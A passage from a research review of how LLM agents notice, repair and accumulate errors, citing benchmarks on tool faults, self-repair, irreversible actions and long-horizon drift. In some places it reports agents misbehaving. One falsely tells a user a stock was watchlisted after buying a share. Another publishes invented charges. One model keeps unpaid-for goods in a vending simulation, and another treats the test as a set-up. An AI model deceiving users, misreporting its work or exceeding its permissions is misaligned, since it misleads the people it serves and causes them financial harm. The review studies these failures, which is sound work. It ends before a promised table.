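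Agents did not always recover from faults they noticed. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as an undisturbed run by the same model. Two undisturbed runs matched 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched almost as often, at 59.6%, but runs in which a tool had disappeared matched only 39.9% of the time, although agents noticed both faults about equally often. The low rate for missing tools agrees with the low recovery rate for explicit permanent faults in ToolMaze and with the failed searches in *Hell or High Water*.

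Reasoning models changed their next action about 10 percentage points more often than the corresponding ordinary models, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

An error message also withholds the false value, which may matter as much as the warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) compares these two effects. Without protection, agents answered wrongly in 74.0% of cases. A warning that left the false value visible only reduced this to 70.1%. The rate fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", and to 1.7% when the scaffold withheld the value. These agents avoided wrong answers by declining to answer, so the user still lacked the information.

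The pattern therefore holds for noticing a fault, avoiding false answers, and recovering when the agent only has to repeat the call. The message helps much less when the agent has to find another approach.

### Faults outside the benchmarks

Injected faults show how an agent responds to a fault, but not how often faults occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogues 315 GitHub records of external services or tools failing and 178 of agents misusing tools. These counts of reported problems do not give a failure rate per call.

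Faults in real services can also be harder to recognise. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that 11 of 15 public research services returned a normal-looking wrong result in response to at least one plausible mistake. Some ignored filters with the wrong name, so an agent that misnamed the publication-year filter could receive papers from every year, and no single entry would look absurd. Zhu and colleagues required their false data to be detectable by common sense, so the ToolMaze recovery rates for silent errors may be higher than agents would achieve with real services.

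Real error messages may also be less helpful than the injected ones. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an audit of tool servers in which the standard error fields flagged 18 of 21 failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

The benchmarks also simplify the damage a fault can do. Kraishan made sure that no fault left the environment partly changed, and in ToolMaze the right response to a temporary error is to call the tool again. A real payment service can time out after the money has left the account. An agent that simply tries again will then pay twice, so it has to find out what the first call did before repeating it.

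## Repairing an agent's own errors

An agent that pays a bill twice after a timeout has added its own error to the tool's. Agents also make many errors when their tools work correctly, such as typing into the wrong field or changing the settings of the wrong phone line. Two studies from late 2026 measured how often agents repair their own errors, and the results look hard to reconcile. Duan and colleagues found that agents resolved 52% of their errors without help. In the SecondChance benchmark, Dokme and colleagues found that, without help, the best of 12 models fully recovered from 16% of errors and the 12 models together from less than 2%.

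### Errors that agents resolve as they go

Duan and colleagues built their dataset, ReInBench, from recordings of agents run by other researchers. In 986 of the 1,259 recordings, the agent used a mouse and keyboard to work in browsers, documents and spreadsheets on a desktop computer. In the other 273, an agent running on GPT-5 worked on websites. Two language models independently marked where each error began, where the agent recognised it, and where it was resolved. Three researchers then checked every label, and re-examined the whole recording if the two models disagreed. An error counted as resolved once it no longer hindered the task, whether the agent had undone it or found another valid route.

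| Model and tasks | Trajectories | Errors | Share resolved | Unresolved errors per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi K2.5 resolved a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and left slightly fewer unresolved. The low figure for GPT-5 does not show that it is worse at repair, because its tasks and scaffold were different and its recordings contained no screenshots, which left the annotators with less evidence that an error had been resolved. The three desktop models are easier to compare. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%.

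The agents typically recognised an error after about one step. The median repair came two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest took 78. These times cover only errors that the agents resolved, so they don't justify waiting for a repair. On desktop tasks, agents resolved 54.8% of their errors, and at least half of those repairs came within two steps. An error still open after two steps therefore had at most about a 38% chance of ever being resolved.

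Agents completed the task much more often when they resolved all of their errors. Among 727 runs with at least one error, the completion rate was 60.0% when the agent resolved every error, 18.0% when it resolved some, and 20.6% when it resolved none. Fixing only some errors seems to help little if a remaining one still spoils the result. Easy tasks may explain part of this pattern, since their errors are probably easier to fix. Even when agents resolved every error, they failed the task in 40% of runs.

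After resolving one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. Some types of error may also just be easy to fix, so that an agent that has fixed one will usually fix the next even if it learned nothing.

A supervisor would ideally step in only when an agent is not going to recover. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, that uses the five steps up to an error to estimate whether the agent will resolve it. Depending on the model, it caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that stayed unresolved, and about 70% of its warnings were right. They did not test whether stepping in after a warning would have rescued the task.

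### Restarting twelve models from the same error

Agents make different errors, so a model with a high repair rate may just make errors that are easy to repair. Dokme and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same errors to repair. Ten openly available models first attempted 487 tasks in 4,568 runs. A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution, such as a wrong value in a database. The researchers selected 129 of these errors after a further AI scan and individual reviews of doubtful cases. For each one, they saved a checkpoint, which restores the environment and the conversation exactly as they were just after the error.

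The checkpoints come from three environments. In τ²-bench (38 checkpoints), the agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a bank. In BFCL (37), it carries out a series of scripted requests, and in AppWorld (54), it uses the simulated personal apps from the goal-stack experiments. The models continued from each checkpoint with four levels of help:

| Condition | What the model receives |
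|---|---|
| Unaided | The conversation so far |
| Notified | A one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake |
| Localized | The notice and the action that was wrong |
| Plan-assisted | Also what the action changed, how to undo it if a way is known, and when to involve the user |

All 12 models ran every τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoint once under each condition, and the ten openly available models also ran AppWorld, for a total of 5,760 runs.

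Dokme and colleagues scored correction separately from complete recovery, judging correction at the end of the run. For a complete recovery, a model must also pass the environment's own test of the task and leave protected data intact. In τ²-bench, it must also fulfil the customer's request, follow company policy, make no false claims, and tell the customer about the error. The model may tell the customer after the repair and does not have to ask permission before making it.

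In one τ²-bench checkpoint, the agent has turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. An unaided model is given a conversation with nothing unusual in it. A notified model is told only that some earlier action was a mistake. In the localized condition, the model is also told that the mistake was the roaming command in message 50. The plan adds instructions to explain the error and ask the customer before reversing the command, and describes how to reverse it.

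To recover completely, the model has to restore the setting on the wrong line, tell the customer what happened, and still solve the problem the customer called about. If it only switched on roaming for the right line, the customer might be satisfied, but the wrong line would still have roaming on. When GPT-6.1-sol had the location of the error, it reversed the change, then reported it, and finished in 14 model calls. When it had the plan, it asked first and needed 18 calls. Some weaker models kept working on the entity that the error had affected, for instance by enabling roaming on the wrong line again or buying data for it. gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of its τ²-bench runs.

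### Correction and complete recovery

The next table shows the percentage of runs that corrected the error and the percentage that recovered completely. The last column shows the complete recovery rate of the best model in each environment, first without help and then with a plan.

| Environment | Corrected, unaided | Recovered, unaided | Corrected, with a plan | Recovered, with a plan | Best model |
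|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 2.0 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 21, then 34 |
| BFCL | 2.5 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 8.3 | 11, then 24 |
| AppWorld | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2, then 11 |

GPT-6.1-sol did best overall. A plan raised its rate of complete recovery from 16% to 27% on τ²-bench and BFCL combined. With a plan, the much smaller Gemma-4-31B beat GPT-6.1-sol on BFCL.

Knowing about the error helped most models little. Together, the 12 models corrected 28 errors unaided, 33 when notified of the error, 33 when also told which action was wrong, and 151 when given a plan. They could read the wrong action in the conversation, so most of them evidently could not work out what it had changed or how to reverse it. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, as its complete recoveries in τ²-bench rose with each level of help, from 8 of 38 to 9, 11 and 13.

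A model can also correct an error but still leave the customer's request unfulfilled. With a plan, Llama 3.3 70B did this all ten times it corrected an error in τ²-bench, so it completed none of the recoveries.

In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's test left the original error in place. Some of these runs ended with a duplicate payment still in place. Dokme and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested GPT-5.5 on the τ²-bench errors for which they knew a fix. Without help, it passed the task's test in 36 of 54 runs but corrected none of the errors. A benchmark that reports only task success would have scored it at 67%.

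Models sometimes undid a correction later in the run, which a check immediately after the repair would miss. In BFCL, models corrected the error in 84 runs with a plan but later undid the correction in 13 of them. The same happened in 4 of 58 such runs in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. Openly available models made ten of the 13 reversals in BFCL, each time after doing something the user had not requested, and nine of those runs ended with the error back in place. In a separate test, the researchers' program made the correction before the model continued, and the models still undid it in 20 of 180 runs.

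An agent that cannot repair an error can still report it, so that a person can try. On the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model in the main study did so in more than 6%. Plans made many models more likely to report the error, but not much better at repairing it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b reported the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none.

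### Why the two rates differ

Many errors in ReInBench are easy to see. If an agent types into the wrong field, the next screenshot usually shows it, and the agent often fixes the problem just by continuing the task. The SecondChance errors all changed stored data or settings, often without leaving a sign that anything was wrong.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that visibility matters. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents on a simulated office desktop, located the earliest error in each run that the agent had never undone, and let the same agent take over again from that point. The agents recovered in only 48 cases. In 33 of these, the error was a slip of execution, such as a misplaced click, although such slips made up just 19% of all the errors. They never recovered from planning errors, such as inventing data instead of looking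 it up.

The stricter standard for complete recovery explains only part of the gap. GPT-6.1-sol corrected just 21% of the SecondChance errors unaided, so its rate would still be far below 52% if correction were enough. However, the two standards for correction also differ. An agent in ReInBench could leave its error in place and work around it, while SecondChance required the effect of the error to be gone.

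Most models in SecondChance also inherited a conversation in which another model had made the error. This is probably not the main reason for their low scores, because the agents that Hu and colleagues tested continued their own runs and did not do much better. Across all the points where they took over, GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. But these cases were unusually hard, because Hu and colleagues used only tasks that the agent had failed three times in a row and only errors that it had already left uncorrected once. Duan and colleagues counted every error, including those that the agent fixed a moment later. An agent could fix most of its errors as it works and still do badly on the ones it missed the first time.

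Ten of the 12 models in SecondChance were openly available, and the smallest had 4 billion parameters. The main study included none of the strongest flagship models, and GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort. SecondChance therefore cannot show how often the best current agents recover, and its results may soon be outdated. In 54 unaided τ²-bench runs on errors with a known fix, GPT-5.5 recovered completely in none and GPT-6.1-sol in 20.

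### Finding the error late

Hu and colleagues also gave their agents hints, and these helped the stronger models much more than the notice and location had helped most models in SecondChance. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each agent recovered:

| Agent | Unaided | Told that an error exists | Told where and what type it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 21.7 | 27.5 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7 | 30.2 | 41.0 |
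| Kimi-K3 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 31.4 |

Much of the difficulty lay in finding the error, but more than half of the runs still failed when the agent was told where it was. In tasks that involved several applications, agents without this hint went back to the application where the error began in only 33% of runs, and otherwise patched the downstream results. When told the error's location, they went back in 93% of runs. With or without the hint, only about one in ten of the runs in which agents went back ended in recovery.

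An error also becomes harder to repair as the agent builds on it. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, constructed 1,216 test cases from errors that agents had made on desktop tasks. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, replays a run up to the error and a few steps beyond, and then lets an agent take over. These are the percentages of tasks that three of the agents completed:

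| Agent | Right after the error | 1 step later | 3 steps later | 5 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |

A five-step delay cut each agent's success rate by between two fifths and a half. The first two rows also show that these success rates depend on more than the ability to recover. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that specialises in locating things on a screen, more than doubled GPT 5.1's success rate but hardly changed how often the agent recognised the error (33.9% without it, 34.6% with it). GPT 5.1 was apparently failing many of these tasks because it could not click accurately.

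Hu and colleagues tested delays of up to 25 steps with agents that could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When the agents took control 25 steps after the error, they could no longer see the screenshot of it, and they recovered in none of 180 cases. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three stronger agents contributed only 19 of those cases and the other three had rarely recovered after any delay. At 20 steps, the stronger agents had recovered in 3 of 30 cases. If their true recovery rate had still been 10% at 25 steps, they would have had about a 13% chance of recovering in none of the 19 cases.

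### Errors that cannot be undone

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of their 129 errors could be fixed. For 57, they found a sequence of permitted actions that removed the error, and ran it to confirm that it worked. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could remove the error. Whether the remaining 57 can be fixed is unknown.

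No run corrected any of the 15 impossible cases, and the models corrected only four of the unknown ones. Including these cases lowers the overall rates. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 54% with a plan, twice its overall rate. For 12 of the 57 fixable errors, however, no model succeeded under any condition.

In one of the impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp to a stock watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at the time, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the company was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but not delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so no later action can restore the order book to its earlier state. "Impossible" is a strict label here, since many users would be content with a cancelled order and an apology.

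The researchers also traced 30 BFCL runs state by state to see when repair became impossible. In nine, it was impossible as soon as the agent made the error. In 14, it was still possible at the end of the run, and in the other seven the researchers could not tell. They found no run in which an error demonstrably became permanent only some steps after the agent made it. In the simple model of contaminated runs, the agent had time to recover before an error became permanent. It has no such time with errors like these nine, so it has to avoid making them.

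In other cases, delay causes the damage. One agent tested by Hu and colleagues had to find all recurring charges in a bank account, list the most expensive ones in a memo, and write about them on a professional network. It saw that the bank's website listed seven automatic payments but opened none of them, and it left the website at step 14. It wrote down four invented subscriptions at step 32 and saved the memo at step 54. Until step 64, it could have returned to the bank's website and redone the list before publishing anything. At that step, it published the invented charges in a post that it could not withdraw. With a better plan at step 65, the agent could have corrected the memo and added a public correction, but people might already have read the post.

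Engineers often deal with errors by resetting the environment or rolling it back to an earlier state. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, point out that an agent usually cannot do this on a live website or a user's own operating system. It has to restore the earlier state through ordinary actions, and a matching screen doesn't prove success, because a hidden file may still be different. Bang and colleagues therefore tested a repair by replaying the remaining steps of a successful run from the repaired state, and counted the repair as failed if the task no longer came out right. Agents rarely restored an earlier state unprompted. With explicit instructions and a description of the state to restore, they succeeded more than ten times as often.

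In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) distinguish between actions an agent can reverse, actions it can only compensate for, and irreversible actions. A refund, for example, compensates for a payment without removing it from the record. Their main experiment tests the double-payment problem, in which the service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives an error. They also ran each task without this fault to check that the agent could do it. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. When the confirmation was lost, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they had managed without the fault.

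The simplest of the three recovery methods in that experiment repeated any failed call, and it duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. More capable models did not make this method safer. Under this method, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and GLM-5.2 in 21.9%. These rates probably reflect the method more than the models' judgement.

Repeating the call is a sensible response if the service has not yet done anything. With the same two models, it led to recovery in 78.4% of cases when the fault occurred before the change and 21.5% when it occurred afterwards. On four tasks with several parts, Sah and colleagues also interrupted the change halfway through, and repeating the call never worked in those cases. Having the scaffold check what had already happened before trying again raised recovery on these tasks from 43.1% to 75.0% after a finished change,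 and from zero to 25.9% after a half-finished one. In one of the half-finished cases, the check could not help because an interrupted operation had left a lock on the files and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

The most effective protection came from the services. A program can attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request so that the service recognises a repeat and does not carry it out again. When Sah and colleagues added support for these keys to all 12 test services, the two larger models recovered in 97.2% of cases and never duplicated an action. Only three of the services supported the keys in the original experiment, and an agent cannot add that support to a bank's payment system.

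## How errors build up over long runs, and attempts to limit them

The simple formula for success on a long task assumes that errors are independent, but the errors Rahman and colleagues counted came in clusters. Their comparison does not show whether one error causes another.

An error could lead to more errors in several ways. Later steps may build on the false result. For example, if an agent creates a database table that wrongly includes deleted records, every report that uses the table will be wrong too. The error also stays in the context, where the model may imitate it. Every failed repair makes the context longer, so the model may overlook something it read earlier. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that, after more than 50 steps, no longer noticed that a job was already running.

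### Errors left in the context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the task. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model needed no outside knowledge, did not have to make a plan, and received no feedback on whether its totals were right.

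Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop isn't due to counting old errors again.

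To find out why accuracy falls over a long run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Differences in difficulty can't explain this effect, because they set the share of errors and kept the task the same. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most probable next text, and a record full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more probable.

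Larger models were less affected by length alone. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but they did worse as the share of errors in those turns rose.

The Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. The scaffold also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. An agent that has edited a file or ordered goods can't ignore its earlier steps, so thinking may protect it less.

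Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents. They read annotated failures from three benchmarks, searching for runs in which the agent kept repeating a mistake. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it can't find an alternative.

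Even a small rise in the error rate matters over a long run. Solved for length, the simple formula gives the number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s if each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps, but a 99% chance of completing only about 10. At 99% accuracy per step, these lengths fall to 69 steps and one step.

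### Drifting away from the usual path

The adding task has only one correct next step, whereas an agent with hundreds of tools can go wrong more gradually. Lee (2026) studied this in *Capable but Unreliable* using Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, with tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops.

Lee calls a tool canonical for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. To keep a model from setting its own standard, Lee left out the runs of all models from the same family. The measure of how closely a run follows the usual path is

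|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|,

where T is the set of tools that the run used and C is the canonical set. If the usual path takes four tools and an agent uses three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee could analyse 488 of these, and the successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than the failed ones. A difference of that size was associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap between successful and failed runs was indistinguishable from zero through the first half and became clear only towards the end. After an agent called a tool outside the usual set, its next call was 22.7 points more likely to be outside the set too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

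Lee concludes that agents gradually drift off the path and that this drift causes them to fail. The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks as explanations, but the drift could be a result of trouble rather than its cause. An agent whose usual approach has failed will probably try other tools, which would also make the gap appear late. The drift also does not escalate unchecked. If each call depended only on the previous one, a series of unusual calls would last about 1.7 calls on average, compared with 1.2 if calls were independent.

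The score also depends only on tool names. An agent that uses the payment tool to pay the wrong person still counts as being on the usual path, so the late gap doesn't show that the decisive errors come late.

Lee also calculated the effect of a monitor that checks these runs three quarters of the way through and restarts the one-third that have strayed furthest. Their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs, and the calculation assumes that the new runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones do. An ordinary restart is just another attempt, and attempts succeeded about 49% of the time across all 515 combinations, which suggests a gain about half as large.

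Such a monitor could address only a small part of the problem, because combinations with mixed results account for only about 15% of all failed runs. The other failed runs come from combinations where the model failed all three times. The monitor also needs a record of successful runs on the same task, and someone has to reset the environment before the new attempt.

### Making the same tasks longer

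In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length directly. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines length as the smallest number of useful actions that complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, and breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one.

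The researchers ran agents on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 through web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. Of the 3,132 trajectories, 1,995 failed. Success rates typically held up when tasks were first lengthened, then dropped abruptly. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length and 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three. If each level had added one equally hard task with independent errors, success at the second length would have been about 86%.

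This is weak evidence that one error makes others more likely, because combined robot tasks can be harder for other reasons. For instance, a block the robot has just placed may be in the way of the next one. The model also wrote its whole plan in advance and the robot ran it in an open loop, so the system could not recover from errors.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40. Wang and colleagues conclude that as tasks grow longer, the dominant failures become planning errors, especially in dividing a task into subtasks, and forgetting. Forgetting here means that the agent stops applying an instruction that is still in its context. Losing information from the context is a separate category, called memory limitation.

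Planning errors were the most common, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. The researchers break the failures down by model and type of task, not by length, so these numbers don't show that the share of planning errors grows with length. Forgetting was rare, accounting for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. These limits come from subtracting the share for memory limitation alone (18.3% and 2.2%) from the combined share for memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions (20.8% and 6.6%).

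The paper is also inconsistent. It puts the same three categories at 27.5% of all failures, which is higher than the figure for either model, and one caption attributes the results to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

HORIZON has a category for errors that accumulate, but it covers just 0.1% of the operating-system failures and none of the others. The labelling may explain this, since an early planning error that spoils later steps probably counts as a planning error. An example in the paper shows how errors can accumulate. An agent's tasks included reporting the total of a cancelled order in an online shop. It found the total, $365.42, but decided to open the video games category before reporting it. It had already made the same detour twice, and it ran out of its 60 permitted steps without giving the answer.

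### Which error decides the outcome

When a run contains many errors, an engineer wants to know which one to fix. *AgentRx* (2026) defines the critical failure as the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, collected AgentErrorBench, a set of 200 annotated failures (100 from ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA and 50 from WebShop). They sort errors by origin: memory, reflection, planning, action, or the surrounding system, which includes step limits and broken tools. In their account, a single root-cause error typically spreads through later decisions.

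AgentErrorBench contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often errors are harmless. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 2,790 runs in which agents gathered information to answer questions, and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones. The most common error, a gap in the evidence, was less closely associated with failure than rarer ones, such as skipping a check or settling too early on one answer.

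In the failed runs, the first error came unusually often near the beginning or the end. The early errors fit the account behind FLARE, in which an early wrong choice leads the agent into a trap. The late ones fit neither that account nor the idea that every long run decays gradually, because those agents had worked for most of the run without a recorded error.

Programs still have difficulty finding the root cause. *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems* (2025) reports an accuracy of at most 33.6%. *Error Trace Regression* does better by comparing each step with what is normal in healthy runs. It flagged 81% of the root-cause steps on the three benchmarks that AgentErrorBench draws on, but this figure doesn't account for false alarms. The method also needs the trace of the whole run, so it may find the error too late to undo the damage.

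### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal for much longer. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, and deliveries can fail. The record of a run is many millions of tokens long. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

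Agents running vending machines used to break down in strange ways. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, a model in an earlier trial outside the simulation offered to meet customers in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and failed to pay refunds it had promised. Scores in the simulation have since risen considerably. The first three results in this table are from early 2026. The others come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

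| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the test, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model earned.

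The balance only indirectly measures how well an agent controls its errors. It also depends on how well the agent prices and bargains, and an agent can often earn back the cost of a bad order. Breaking rules can also raise the balance. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model in these tests, came 12th in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The model recognised the test and correctly suspected throughout the year that events were part of it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it took this for a set-up. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have influenced its decisions all year, although the article does not establish that the suspicion caused this caution.

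In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents run real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Many new businesses lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence about whether the agents can stay on task.

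### Summaries, progress files and checkpoints

If errors in the context lead to more errors, removing them should help. The most common method is to summarise the context when it is nearly full. The scaffold prompts the model to write down the goal, the results so far and the open problems. It then replaces the older part of the context with this summary and keeps the latest exchanges word for word.

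In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues tried the simpler method of keeping only the most recent turns. Gemma3 12B did better with fewer turns in its context. But it needed only its last total to continue, and most agents need more. An instruction never to touch a certain folder may still apply hundreds of steps later. A summary can omit such an instruction or present a guess as fact.

A progress file keeps the important information outside the context. The procedure usually looks like this:

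1. At the start, the agent writes the goal, the constraints and a list of subtasks into a file.
2. After each subtask, it records what it did, how it checked the result, and which jobs are still running.
3. The scaffold ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context.
4. The agent reads the file, compares it with the actual state of the files or database, and begins the next subtask.

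Such a file might have reminded the agent in *InnovatorBench* of the running job. It would have done little for the office agent that renamed its own account, because that agent would have written that it was waiting for Alex's reply, and each new session would have kept waiting. It is therefore essential to compare the file with the actual state, as in step 4. Support for progress files comes mainly from developers' experience, without controlled measurements of how much they help.

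A checkpoint also saves the environment. The scaffold stores the files and data whenever the work passes a verifier. If a later check fails, it restores the last good state and starts a new session with the task, the progress file and a note on what went wrong. It has to replace both the context and the environment, because a new context alone would leave the damage in place with no record of it, and restoring only the environment would leave the agent with a record of changes that no longer exist.

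Checking work at intervals and repeating failed segments can greatly raise the completion rate. Without repairs, an agent completes the 500-step task with a 1% error rate per step only 0.7% of the time. If a perfect verifier checks the work every 50 steps and the scaffold repeats any segment that fails, each attempt at a segment succeeds 60.5% of the time, so a segment takes about 1.65 attempts on average. The agent always finishes eventually, after an average of about 830 steps.

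However, if the verifier misses one faulty segment in ten, the chance that all ten finished segments are correct falls to about 53%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the scaffold can fully restore the environment, which it can't do for sent emails or most live websites. The support for checkpoints, too, comes mostly from engineering practice.

### Separate reviewers

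A reviewer is a second model, or a second call to the same model, that checks the agent's work. The scaffold gives it the task and the trajectory, and the agent receives feedback on any fault it finds before continuing or trying again. Tsui's experiments suggest why this could work better than asking the agent to check itself, since models corrected far more errors in a user's message than in their own replies.

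Self-checking had mixed results in the adding task. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

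The evidence for a separate reviewer is better. *AgentDebug*, a later version of the work behind AgentErrorBench, describes a program that looks for the root-cause error in a run and gives the agent corrective feedback. The program improved task success on ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop by a relative 26%, so an agent that solved half of its tasks would solve 63%. A specially trained reviewer with about 4 billion parameters detected errors better than the much more general GPT-4.1. These three benchmarks are well suited to retrying because mistakes on them do no lasting damage.

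A reviewer can also intervene too often. More than a third of the successful runs in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* contained errors. A reviewer that stopped the agent at every error would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded anyway.

### Tracking the state of the task

A summary discards the original observations. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a scaffold that keeps them all and selects a few for each decision. Adaptive Consistency Graph, or ACG, works as follows:

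1. After every action, the scaffold divides the result into small records and notes which action produced each one.
2. It links records with similar content or a common source, which produces a graph.
3. Before the next decision, it searches the graph for records related to the original task and records related to the latest event. It takes up to eight in total, alternating between the two lists, and adds their neighbours.
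4. It groups these records under the exact words of the requirement that they concern. It makes this connection only if the agent had declared which requirement the action was for.
5. It puts as much of the result as fits into at most 5,000 tokens and shows it to the agent. The rest stays in the graph for later.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for each decision, so the agent can see a requirement from the beginning again after hundreds of steps. The graph does not check whether a record is true.

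The researchers compared ACG with ReAct and several other systems, including ACON, which compresses the agent's history, and COMPASS, which manages the context separately from the actions. DeepPlanning consists of shopping and travel tasks with strict constraints, BrowseComp-Plus of questions about a fixed collection of documents, and SWE-bench Lite of software repairs. Each agent could take about 100 actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

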